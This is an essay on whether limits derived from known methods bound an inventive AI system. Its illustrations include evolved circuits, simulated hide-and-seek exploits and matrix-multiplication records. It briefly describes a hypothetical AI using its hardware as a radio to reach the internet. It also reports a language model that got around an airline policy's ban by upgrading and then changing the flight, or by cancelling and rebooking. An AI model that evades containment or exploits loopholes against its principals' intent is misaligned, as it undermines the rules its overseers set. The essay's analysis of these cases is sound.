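# Can capability bounds based on existing methods hold for an open-ended AI system that invents new methods?

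## What a capability bound is, and what it can rest on

People often show that every known method is too slow or not accurate enough for a task, and conclude that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will fail at the task too. This conclusion is a capability bound, a claim that a system cannot do better than a stated level at a stated task. It follows fairly directly if the system only runs methods that people already have. It is much less clear what follows for a system that looks for its own methods, because nobody can test a method that has not been found yet.

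The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. A sceptic has a good argument that an AI system, given the structure of a crystal that nobody has measured, could not calculate the gap to within 1 per cent. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons, but writing down its full solution for $N$ electrons, on a grid with $K$ points per direction, takes $K^{3N}$ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons in total, so even a coarse grid of ten points per direction gives $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. The faster versions of density functional theory, the standard approach, tend to make gaps too small. GW, a better approximation, takes computing time that grows as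 the fourth power of the number of atoms, as Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) note in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*. If a GW calculation on 100 electrons takes 100 minutes, one on 10,000 electrons takes about 19,000 years.

The part about time is already starting to fail. In *Deep Learning GW Quasiparticle Hamiltonians for Many-Body Excited-State Electronic Structure at Scale*, Gong, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on GW results for small crystals, then applied it to diamond crystals with about 3,500 atoms and nearly 14,000 outer electrons. The network needed about 5 hours of processor time per crystal, and extracting the energies took roughly another 14 hours for each electron momentum they examined. They tried only two materials, and the network can at best reproduce GW, including its errors. For molecules, *Accurate and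 scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) describes a learned approximation called Skala that is more accurate than methods requiring more computation, while needing only about as much computation as the faster ones.

The part about accuracy still stands. Carvalho and colleagues trained a network to correct the errors of calculations that need little computing power. On materials outside its training set, the corrected gaps still differed from experiment by about 0.47 electronvolts on average, far more than 1 per cent in a collection where the median gap was 2.2. The measurements aren't accurate to 1 per cent either. Where the literature held several values for one material, the highest and lowest were typically 0.20 electronvolts apart. For many materials, then, nobody could currently confirm that a prediction was accurate to 1 per cent, though nobody has proved such accuracy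 impossible.

The sceptic's argument mixes different kinds of support. A capability bound can rest on any of four things:

1. A proof about the task. Nobody can be sure of identifying a number between 1 and 1,000 with nine yes-or-no questions, because nine answers form only 512 patterns.
2. A proof about a method. Theorists have shown that certain families of techniques for multiplying matrices cannot get below a certain number of steps, however cleverly anyone applies them.
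3. A hypothesis that rests on failed attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that a logic problem called 3-SAT has no fast algorithm, and the main case for it was that nobody had found one.
4. A measurement or a trend. The average miss of 0.47 electronvolts is one.

The guessing game also shows why a proof about what a task requires is a proof about capability. A lower bound of ten questions is also an upper bound on what anyone can do with fewer. Nine questions can lead to at most 512 different final answers, so a guesser with nine questions is right for at most 512 of the 1,000 numbers. No strategy can beat 51.2 per cent on a number drawn at random. The bound is method-independent, meaning that it covers even strategies nobody has thought of. But it holds only within a stated model of the task, in which the guesser learns nothing except the yes-or-no answers. It doesn't apply to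 someone who sees the number reflected in a window.

A proof about a method gives a bound specific to that method, which complexity theorists call a barrier. Such a bound can be rigorous and can help researchers rule out approaches, but a different method may exceed it. A hardness hypothesis is an unproved assumption that a problem has no fast algorithm. It applies to all methods, but the evidence for it comes only from methods people have tried.

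The band gap argument rests on facts about existing methods, not on a proof about the task. The figure of $10^{84}$ is the storage needed for one way of recording the answer, the 19,000 years is the running time of one algorithm, and the missing 1 per cent describes results so far. Mathematics surely sets some limit on the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, but that doesn't establish where the limit lies.

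### Systems that keep producing new things

How far a bound is at risk depends on what kind of system it is supposed to hold for. The demanding case is an open-ended system, for which Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which might be scientific papers, aircraft designs or ways of playing Go. An observer watches the sequence and keeps a statistical model of it. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error when the model built from the artifacts up to time $t$ predicts the artifact of a later time $T$. The system shows novelty if

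$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: whatever the observer has seen, and however far ahead they look, some still later artifact is harder for them to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that a longer history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

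Each condition excludes something the other allows. An observer can learn the statistics of the noise on a television showing static, but after that the static offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, there is always something new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players, who keep meeting strategies in it that they did not expect and can learn from. An oracle that already knew optimal play, and scored each version of such a program only by its results against that play, would find nothing new in any of them.

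If $t$ is fixed, the observer has stopped learning and keeps predicting from an old model. Novelty then means that for any artifact there is a later one with a higher expected prediction error, so the expected errors have no maximum. An analyst who lists the known methods today, derives a bound from the list and never revisits it is in much the same position.

This supports only limited conclusions. The errors can keep growing without ever becoming large (½, ¾, ⅞ and so on satisfies the condition), and they are errors about whatever the observer chose to score, which may be the style of the solutions and unrelated to their quality. The observer also chooses what to score before seeing the system at work. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, similarly objects that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to fix the dimensions of analysis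 in advance, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody fully anticipated. Open-ended search can also miss simple strategies. Hughes and colleagues point out that researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies that amateurs can learn but that the programs' own training had never turned up.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability together do not show an agent getting better at anything. They ask how much information about its environment an agent needs in order to reach a given level of reward, and they call the environment open-ended if an agent can keep reaching levels for which this amount grows in proportion to time. On their definition an environment with a finite list of actions never qualifies. Picking out one of $n$ actions takes at most $\log n$ units of information,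 and no reward in that environment can require more. (This is less of a comfort than it sounds. Chess has finitely many strategies too, and the logarithm of their number is still far beyond anything a player could use up.)

Zhu and Van Roy's positive example is more useful for thinking about bounds. It has an endless row of switches, each of which raises or lowers the reward by a hidden amount. About one switch in six helps, but the average switch lowers the reward. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches and sees a noisy total. They prove that this environment is open-ended, and that it stays open-ended when the total only sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. In that version, an agent can keep finding better combinations forever, but its chance of winning never reaches 100 per cent. Endless discovery is compatible with a fixed ceiling, so showing that a system is open-ended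 does not by itself refute any particular bound.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess, and chess in a room

The usual reason to distrust a bound on a very capable system is that whoever states it may not know all the system's options. Yudkowsky (2015) named this condition in *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot predict sharply what it can and can't do there.

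People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and in a game on paper even a superintelligence can do no better than draw against someone who has. In chess, the rules are known but nobody can search all the games, and a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do. The rules still support some firm bounds on what can happen on the board. For example, a player with only a king and one bishop cannot checkmate a bare king, and we can prove this from how the pieces move, without surveying chess strategy.

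A player who can act in the room around the board, and wants to win by any means, has options that no chess book covers, such as bribing the opponent, drugging them, or moving a piece while they look away. The bound about the bishop is still a correct theorem about chess, but it no longer limits who can win the match. This hardly matters for an ordinary chess program because, as Yudkowsky says, the novice knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. He worries about agents that can affect more of the world than such a program can, even when the game is tic-tac-toe. A machine that could use its own transistors as a radio transmitter, and so get onto the internet, would have options beyond marking squares on the grid.

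In this vocabulary, a domain is rich when we don't know all its rules or can't search everything they allow, so unlisted options may exist. Chess on the board is rich only because it is too big to search. The room where the game is played adds influences that nobody has written down.

Under strong uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that we don't, and uses them in strategies that we would not recognise as good even if we saw them beforehand. Someone in the 10th century, asked to guess how people of the 20th would cool a house, might have suggested choosing a cooler site or leading a stream through the living room. They could not have suggested an air conditioner, and a complete drawing of one would not have helped, because nothing they knew connected squeezing a gas with cooling a room. A 10th-century bound on how cool a house could be kept in August, carefully worked out from every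 known method, would have been wrong for reasons that the person who set it had no way to look up. The difference lay in knowledge, since people in both centuries had the same brains.

### What known physical law rules out

But we understand basic physics far better than people did in the 10th century. The physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the laws underlying everyday phenomena are completely known. Modern physics consists of effective field theories, each of which specifies the energies and interaction strengths at which it applies. Once experimenters have tested such a theory throughout a range, we have good reason to expect it to keep holding there, whatever they discover outside that range. They have tested the current theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity, at all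 the energies that matter to biology, chemistry and technology.

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, responds to an earlier statement of the claim by arguing that the leading minds of many periods would have said the same, the ancient Greeks probably and the physicists after Newton certainly. This is a fair warning about confidence, but it does not quite answer the argument, because the claim about specified ranges is new. Newton's theory came with no indication of the speeds at which it would fail, and it still worked within its old range after Einstein.

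If Carroll is right, some bounds hold for any agent. No agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. No heat engine working between 900 and 300 kelvin will turn more than two thirds of its heat into work. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to energy supply and design ("ANI" is narrow AI, built for one domain, and "AGI" is general AI). A superintelligence will have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon and carry it to where it is used. Designs that fit the same laws well may therefore look familiar.

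The essay's evidence is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess in under 24 hours and decisively beat the reigning champion program. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and researchers found many human concepts in its network. Experts can follow most of its moves. It found no secret shortcut to winning and still lost 24 games out of 1,200. This is a strong precedent for well-understood domains, which include much of industry.

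Readers of the essay replied that Go had turned out differently, since Go programs play openings that experts had thought bad, and professionals have since copied them. Yudkowsky himself replied that chess is most of the way towards tic-tac-toe, and that poorly understood domains put the weaker mind at a greater disadvantage. He said modern Russia could conquer the Earth of the 11th century. Another reader doubted this, arguing that extra intelligence might reach diminishing returns sooner in a messy domain. Russia would also bring its whole economy, the reader said, while 200 people with modern knowledge and no equipment might not get far. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that would settle whether greater intelligence is more or less of an advantage in poorly understood domains.

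Physical law rules out tasks that would break it, whatever the method, but it mostly gives no bound on tasks that merely defeat today's methods. The laws of nature already permitted air conditioners in the 10th century. Carroll's claim concerns the laws at one level of description, and knowing those laws is far from knowing everything they permit. For example, physicists have the equation for the band gap but cannot extract the number from it. Even the heat-engine limit doesn't cover every way of turning fuel into work, because a fuel cell does this and is not a heat engine.

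Uncontainability also raises a problem, because "it would think of something" can be said in reply to any bound, including a true one. Showing that an argument for a bound is weak removes a reason to believe the bound, but it gives no reason to think the task is possible. The agent also has finite time and computing power, so it can't do a calculation that no possible method could complete within those limits.

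### Predicting moves and predicting results

Some writers go further and argue that nobody can predict a smarter agent at all. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

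The proof needs several repairs. A person with a copy of the program can predict its moves by running it, without being as intelligent as the program, so Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to prediction without machine aid. The person must also predict as fast as the machine decides, because someone who takes a month to work out what the machine decides in a second could not have replaced it. And the contradiction arises only if the person gets all the decisions right. Someone could predict nine moves in ten, or every move in tic-tac-toe, and the machine would still be superior. The repaired claim is roughly that, in any domain where an agent outperforms every human, no unaided human can foresee all its choices as fast as it makes them. Yampolskiy himself allows that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

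More importantly, the proof is about actions, whereas a capability bound is about results, and the same forecast of actions can go with opposite forecasts of results. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A spectator assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's next move, perhaps 5 per cent to each of 20 legal moves. A hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

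So unpredictable moves neither rule out a bound nor support one. The spectator knows that Deep Blue will play at least well enough to beat its opponent, which is a floor on its ability. A capability bound is a ceiling, and confidence that an agent is good at achieving its goals does not provide one. The ceiling has to come from the task. Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion of this kind from the physicist Michael Nielsen, that even after machines dominate we could still use the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

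Where no such exclusion is available, forecasters can still predict results from experience. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes this as a field of research, which would predict a system's performance and safety rather than its full behaviour. Its opening example has six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5 per cent overall. For one of them, a simple curve based only on how winding the road is predicts quite well where the system will succeed. A passenger could use the curve to plan a journey without knowing how the car will steer. But the curve comes from roads the system has already driven, and if the system found a better way to take bends, forecasters would need a new curve.

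## Evolved circuits and simulated players that used what their designers had not listed

The simplest way for a capability bound to fail is for it to rest on an incomplete list of possible actions. In an early and well-documented case from the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer program design an electronic circuit by trial and error. The program produced a working circuit that relied on behaviour digital engineers are trained to keep out of their designs.

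### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and could pass signals to its four neighbours. A whole circuit took 1,800 bits to specify.

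The circuit had one input and one output. The input carried a square wave, a voltage that alternates between high and low, at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second. The output was supposed to be 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial for a circuit with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the wave, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster wave lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. A signal passing through all 100 cells in a row would come out within 500 nanoseconds, far too soon to compare one part of the wave with the next. Thompson reports that many people thought the task impossible. The arithmetic didn't prove that it was, because cells connected in a loop can in principle keep time for longer.

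Thompson's program was an evolutionary algorithm, which copies, varies and selects candidate designs. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged to the next generation. The program bred the other 49 from parents it selected, favoring those with high scores. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

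Nothing in the first generation could do the task. The best string produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 it separated the tones except for some rapid glitches, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

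Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. He froze the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and left it frozen if the circuit still worked as well as before. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no connected path to the output. One sent its result to no other cell, yet freezing it degraded the circuit badly. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later tests traced their influence to small changes in the delays of signals running beside them. The timing may depend on stray capacitance, which is unintended charge storage in the chip, but engineers who simulated the circuit or rebuilt it from separate parts could not get either version to work.

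A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output quickly goes to one of two extremes. Designers follow rules that keep the gates at those extremes so they can reason about ones and zeros and ignore the physics. Thompson's program followed no such rules and scored each circuit only by its output.

This freedom made the circuit fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the population was exposed to during the run, but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another member of the population worked almost perfectly there and 100 more generations restored full performance. These results give more reason to doubt that such circuits could be mass-produced than to doubt that a single one could work.

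### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an even odder result from a similar experiment. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave on its own, at 25,000 cycles per second. Oscillators normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but large capacitors are hard to put on a chip, so he gave the search ten transistors, a board of programmable switches and no capacitors. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise.

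Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only weak signals with an unsteady frequency. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Some of Layzell's other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

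The ten real oscillators show that the task was possible without the usual part. The radio circuits show only that a circuit could score well without oscillating, which is a weaker result because Layzell wanted oscillators.

Bird and Layzell also argue that no simulation could have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulation has to decide beforehand which features of the surroundings can affect the circuit, and nobody simulating ten transistors would have included the computer on the next desk.

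### Hide-and-seek

A programmer who writes every rule of a simulated world may still not know what the rules allow. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated players trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. A player could move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so the other team couldn't move it. The seekers stood still for the first 40 per cent of the game. After that, the hiders earned a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when any was visible, and the seekers got the opposite. The players got no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

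At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together into shelters and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers were moving ramps up to the shelters and jumping in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelters.

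The researchers expected the progression to end there, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box across the floor to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because a move command pushed a player even when it was not standing on the ground, and a box the player was gripping moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the project that there were strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

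In a variant of the game, the seekers had to collect food pellets and the hiders had to protect them. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, before play began, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

### A customer-service agent in 2025

These experiments are old and used simple learners. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of a new language model, describes a more recent case. Anthropic ran the model on τ2-bench, a test in which an AI agent deals with simulated customers according to a written policy. In one scenario, a distressed airline customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the test's designers expected a refusal. But the policy also lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in the other cabins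 change their flights. The model worked out that the customer could pay to upgrade first and then change the flight.

The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic's technical report on the model adds that in other conversations the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The model's score on the airline part of the test rose from 70.1 to 87.8 per cent when Anthropic corrected the faults it had found there, including these loopholes. The behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that no method of getting a changed flight was acceptable. Anthropic advises businesses that want to "prevent specific outcomes, rather than merely specific methods" to write their policies precisely.

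The airline's rule was in effect a method-specific bound, because it blocked only one way of changing a flight. The rewritten rule covered the result instead. Unlike Thompson's program, the model did not need thousands of attempts at this task. It found the workaround by reading the policy and reasoning about it, although it had already been trained on a vast amount of other material.

### Listed actions and actual actions

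The designers in these cases knew every available command. Thompson knew every bit that the program could set, OpenAI's researchers had themselves written the commands for moving, grabbing and locking, and the airline policy named each permitted step. But they had not worked out what the commands would do physically, or what someone could achieve by combining them. A complete list of an interface's commands therefore does not cover everything that can be done with them.

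Write $L$ for the options an analyst has considered, $W$ for all the options the world really offers, and $f(a)$ for how good a result option $a$ gives. Since $L$ is part of $W$,

$$\max_{a \in L} f(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in W} f(a).$$

So the best result on the list is a lower bound on what is possible, though people often use it as an upper bound. To justify that use, the analyst needs a separate argument that nothing outside the list does better.

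*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why such an argument is hard to give for an agent in the physical world. Alexei, an imaginary agent, plays a video game that he affects only through the controller and observes only through the screen, and he can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy, a second imaginary agent, is part of the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of material. No controller marks where her influence begins and ends, so she has no well-defined inputs and outputs. Engineers draw their diagrams as if every system were in Alexei's position. Thompson's diagram had one wire in and one wire out, but the temperature of the room and the activity of unconnected cells also affected the result.

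Being embedded also limits the agent. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it, and the true world isn't among the hypotheses she considers. An agent that planned a tone detector using the standard model of logic gates would have missed Thompson's circuit for the same reason a human designer would. Thompson's program avoided this problem because it had no model of the chip and tested each design on the real one. An agent that must plan without such tests can choose only among the options its model includes, which may be far fewer than the options it has.

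### What the searches needed

Thompson's run took about 250,000 tests at five seconds each. At one test a day, which would be quick for many experiments in biology, it would have taken nearly 700 years. There are about $10^{542}$ possible settings, so the search worked only because slightly better circuits scored slightly higher. An earlier search failed when Thompson scored circuits only by whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1.

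The hide-and-seek results also depended on the setup. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the number and positions of everything, they saw only two stages of strategy. When they trained the players on much smaller batches of experience, the players never learned to defend against ramps. Someone who had run only these smaller experiments might have concluded that such players couldn't learn to. But even the full game probably had no further strategies to find. The researchers say that its space of strategies is "inherently bounded", and the seekers never acted outside the simulator.

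We also can't tell from these cases how often bounds of this kind fail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results from evolutionary algorithms, chosen from 90 submissions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) does the same for modern machine learning and concludes that unexpected solutions are common. But both works collected only surprises, so they leave out experiments where the designers' expectations held.

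Nothing in these experiments broke the physical laws that applied to it. For the seekers, those laws were the simulator's rules, which allowed box surfing, even though a real person standing on a box can't glide across a warehouse by holding on to it. A bound based on real physics would therefore have wrongly ruled out box surfing in the game.

These cases refute bounds that rest on a list of known techniques or intended uses, but not bounds that follow from the task itself. For example, suppose one of Thompson's two tones begins and the input goes from low to high. The tones are identical for the next 50,000 nanoseconds, which is how long the faster one stays high. If the input wire is a circuit's only source of information about the tone, no design can reliably tell the two apart sooner. An engineer would still have to check that condition, since a circuit like Layzell's might pick up radio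 waves from the tone generator before the tone arrived.

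## Matrix multiplication: a limit on known methods and a limit on all methods

Theorists had proved exact limits on their own best techniques for matrix multiplication years before AI systems made much progress on the problem. Nobody had proved what a hundred logic cells or a team of simulated seekers could or couldn't do. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model went past one of the matrix multiplication limits, and then proved a limit that applies to every technique.

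A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ gives a third, $C$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = a_{i1}b_{1j} + a_{i2}b_{2j} + \dots + a_{in}b_{nj}.$$

The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices uses $n^3$ multiplications, $n$ for each of the $n^2$ entries in the product. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the lowest power of $n$ that methods can get arbitrarily close to. Formally, it is the infimum of the numbers $\tau$ for which some method multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices in at most a constant times $n^\tau$ arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method shows that $\omega$ is at most 3. It is at least 2 because, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams note, any algorithm must output $n^2$ entries.

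### Strassen's seven multiplications

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two $2 \times 2$ matrices with seven multiplications, where the schoolbook method uses eight. He computed

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11},\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}), & m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),\\
m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}, & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}),\\
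m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}), &&
\end{aligned}$$

and obtained the four entries of the result by adding and subtracting:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7, & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5,\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4, & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6.
\end{aligned}$$

For example, $m_3+m_5 = a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The two middle terms cancel and leave the correct $c_{12}$.

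The recipe never relies on $ab$ being equal to $ba$, so the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two large matrices, cut each into four blocks, apply the recipe to the blocks, and treat each of the seven block products in the same way. If $n = 2^k$, only single numbers are left after $k$ rounds, and the recipe has used $7^k$ multiplications instead of $8^k$. Since $k = \log_2 n$,

$$7^k = 7^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}.$$

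The recipe uses more additions than the schoolbook method, but adding large blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them, so the extra additions don't raise the exponent. For $n = 1{,}024$, the number of multiplications falls from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Similarly, any recipe that multiplies $v \times v$ matrices with $r$ products gives the bound $\omega \le \log r / \log v$.

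### The laser method

Later progress came from studying computations other than matrix products. Here, a tensor is a three-dimensional table of numbers that describes a rule for combining two lists into a third. Each number in the third list is a weighted sum of products, and the tensor's entry $(i,j,k)$ is the weight that the product of the first list's $i$-th number and the second list's $j$-th number has in the third list's $k$-th number. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of multiplications that can carry out the rule. The tensor for multiplying $2 \times 2$ matrices contains eight 1s, but its rank is at most 7 because Strassen's recipe uses only seven multiplications.

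In 1986 Strassen introduced the laser method, which starts from a tensor that does a lot of work for few multiplications and extracts matrix products from it. In outline it has four steps:

1. Choose a cheap tensor. The standard choice has long been one that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990. For a whole number $q$, it adds up $3q+3$ products of pairs, but $q+2$ multiplications are enough to compute it to any accuracy. (Theorists have shown that recipes with an error that can be made as small as desired give the same $\omega$ as exact ones.) The tensor consists of six small matrix products, which overlap because they share inputs and outputs.
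2. Nest many copies of the tensor inside one another, as Strassen's blocks nest. This gives an enormous number of larger matrix products, which still overlap.
3. Set many of the inputs and outputs to zero, so that the surviving matrix products no longer share anything.
4. Count the survivors. By an inequality of Arnold Schönhage's, if $r$ multiplications are enough for separate products of square matrices with $n_1, \dots, n_p$ rows, then $n_1^\omega + \dots + n_p^\omega \le r$.

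The third step throws away useful work, and for decades researchers improved the bound very slowly by throwing away less. Coppersmith and Winograd reached 2.3755, and in 2020 Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the record from 2.37287 to 2.37286. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that the method had reached its limit with their paper.

### What the barriers covered

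Two theorems that Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015, summarised in the reference page *Matrix Multiplication*, supported this judgement. The first showed that the laser method, as then applied to powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, could not yield any bound below 2.3725. The second showed that a broader version, which can also merge surviving matrix products into larger ones before counting them, could not yield a bound below about 2.3078.

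In 2019, Josh Alman studied the more general universal method, which can use any substitution of variables to convert powers of a tensor into matrix products. He showed that this method cannot prove a bound below 2.16805 if it starts from a Coppersmith–Winograd tensor.

All three bounds apply only to specific methods, so their exact wording matters. In 2022 Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou reached an exponent of 2.371866, below 2.3725, using the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor and what was still called the laser method. They had found a different way to analyse the pieces, so the first theorem of 2015 no longer applied to their work, though the second still did.

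The record of August 2026 came from the same line of work. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* treats the laser method as a search for the numbers that waste least. It reformulates this optimisation problem so that a larger version can be solved, then refines the result with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs, test them and keep revising the best. This lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Even a far more capable optimiser could not have taken this approach below 2.3078, because the theorem applies to every choice of the numbers.

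### Changing the method

OpenAI's bounds of late September and early October came from an unreleased model and did not use the laser method.

| Date | Upper bound on $\omega$ | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1986 | 2.48 | the laser method |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor |
| 2020 | 2.37286 | refined laser method |
| 2022 | 2.371866 | new analysis of the pieces |
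| 2024 | 2.371339 | further refinement |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | larger optimisation, AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | polynomial multiplication |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | polynomial multiplication, stronger argument |

From 1990 to August 2026, researchers lowered the exponent by 0.0043. The change of method then lowered it by another 0.121 in about two months, about 28 times as much. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, the August improvement reduces the number of operations by 0.2 per cent. Lowering the exponent from its August value to 2.25 divides the number of operations by more than five.

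The new proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial with $a$ coefficients by one with $b$ coefficients term by term takes $ab$ multiplications. But the product has only $a+b-1$ coefficients, and its values at $a+b-1$ points determine them. So one can evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the two values at each point, and recover the product's coefficients from the results. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, this takes 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

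There is also a simple link to matrices. If the first polynomial is just a number, multiplying it by the second is the same as multiplying a number by a row of $b$ numbers, which is a (trivial) matrix product. The problem is to break long polynomial products down into trivial ones without losing the saving. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, set out three conversions that do this:

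- **Trading lengths.** Two multiplications of the same polynomial $f$ by polynomials with $b$ coefficients can do the work of one multiplication by a polynomial with $b+1$ coefficients and one by a polynomial with $b-1$.
- **Three for one.** One multiplication of $f$, which has $a$ coefficients, by a polynomial with $3b+a-1$ coefficients can do the work of three smaller ones. The lowest $b$ and the highest $b$ coefficients carry two of them. The third fits in between, with the roles of one input and the output exchanged.
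- **Separating.** The products obtained so far all share $f$, but Schönhage's inequality needs products that share nothing. One more polynomial multiplication serves to pull them apart, and the conversion uses it up only partly.

A version by Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, shows where the saving comes from. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial $A$ by $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$. We multiply $A$ only by $P_1 - zP_2$ and by $P_2 - zP_3$, shift the second result by one place, and add:

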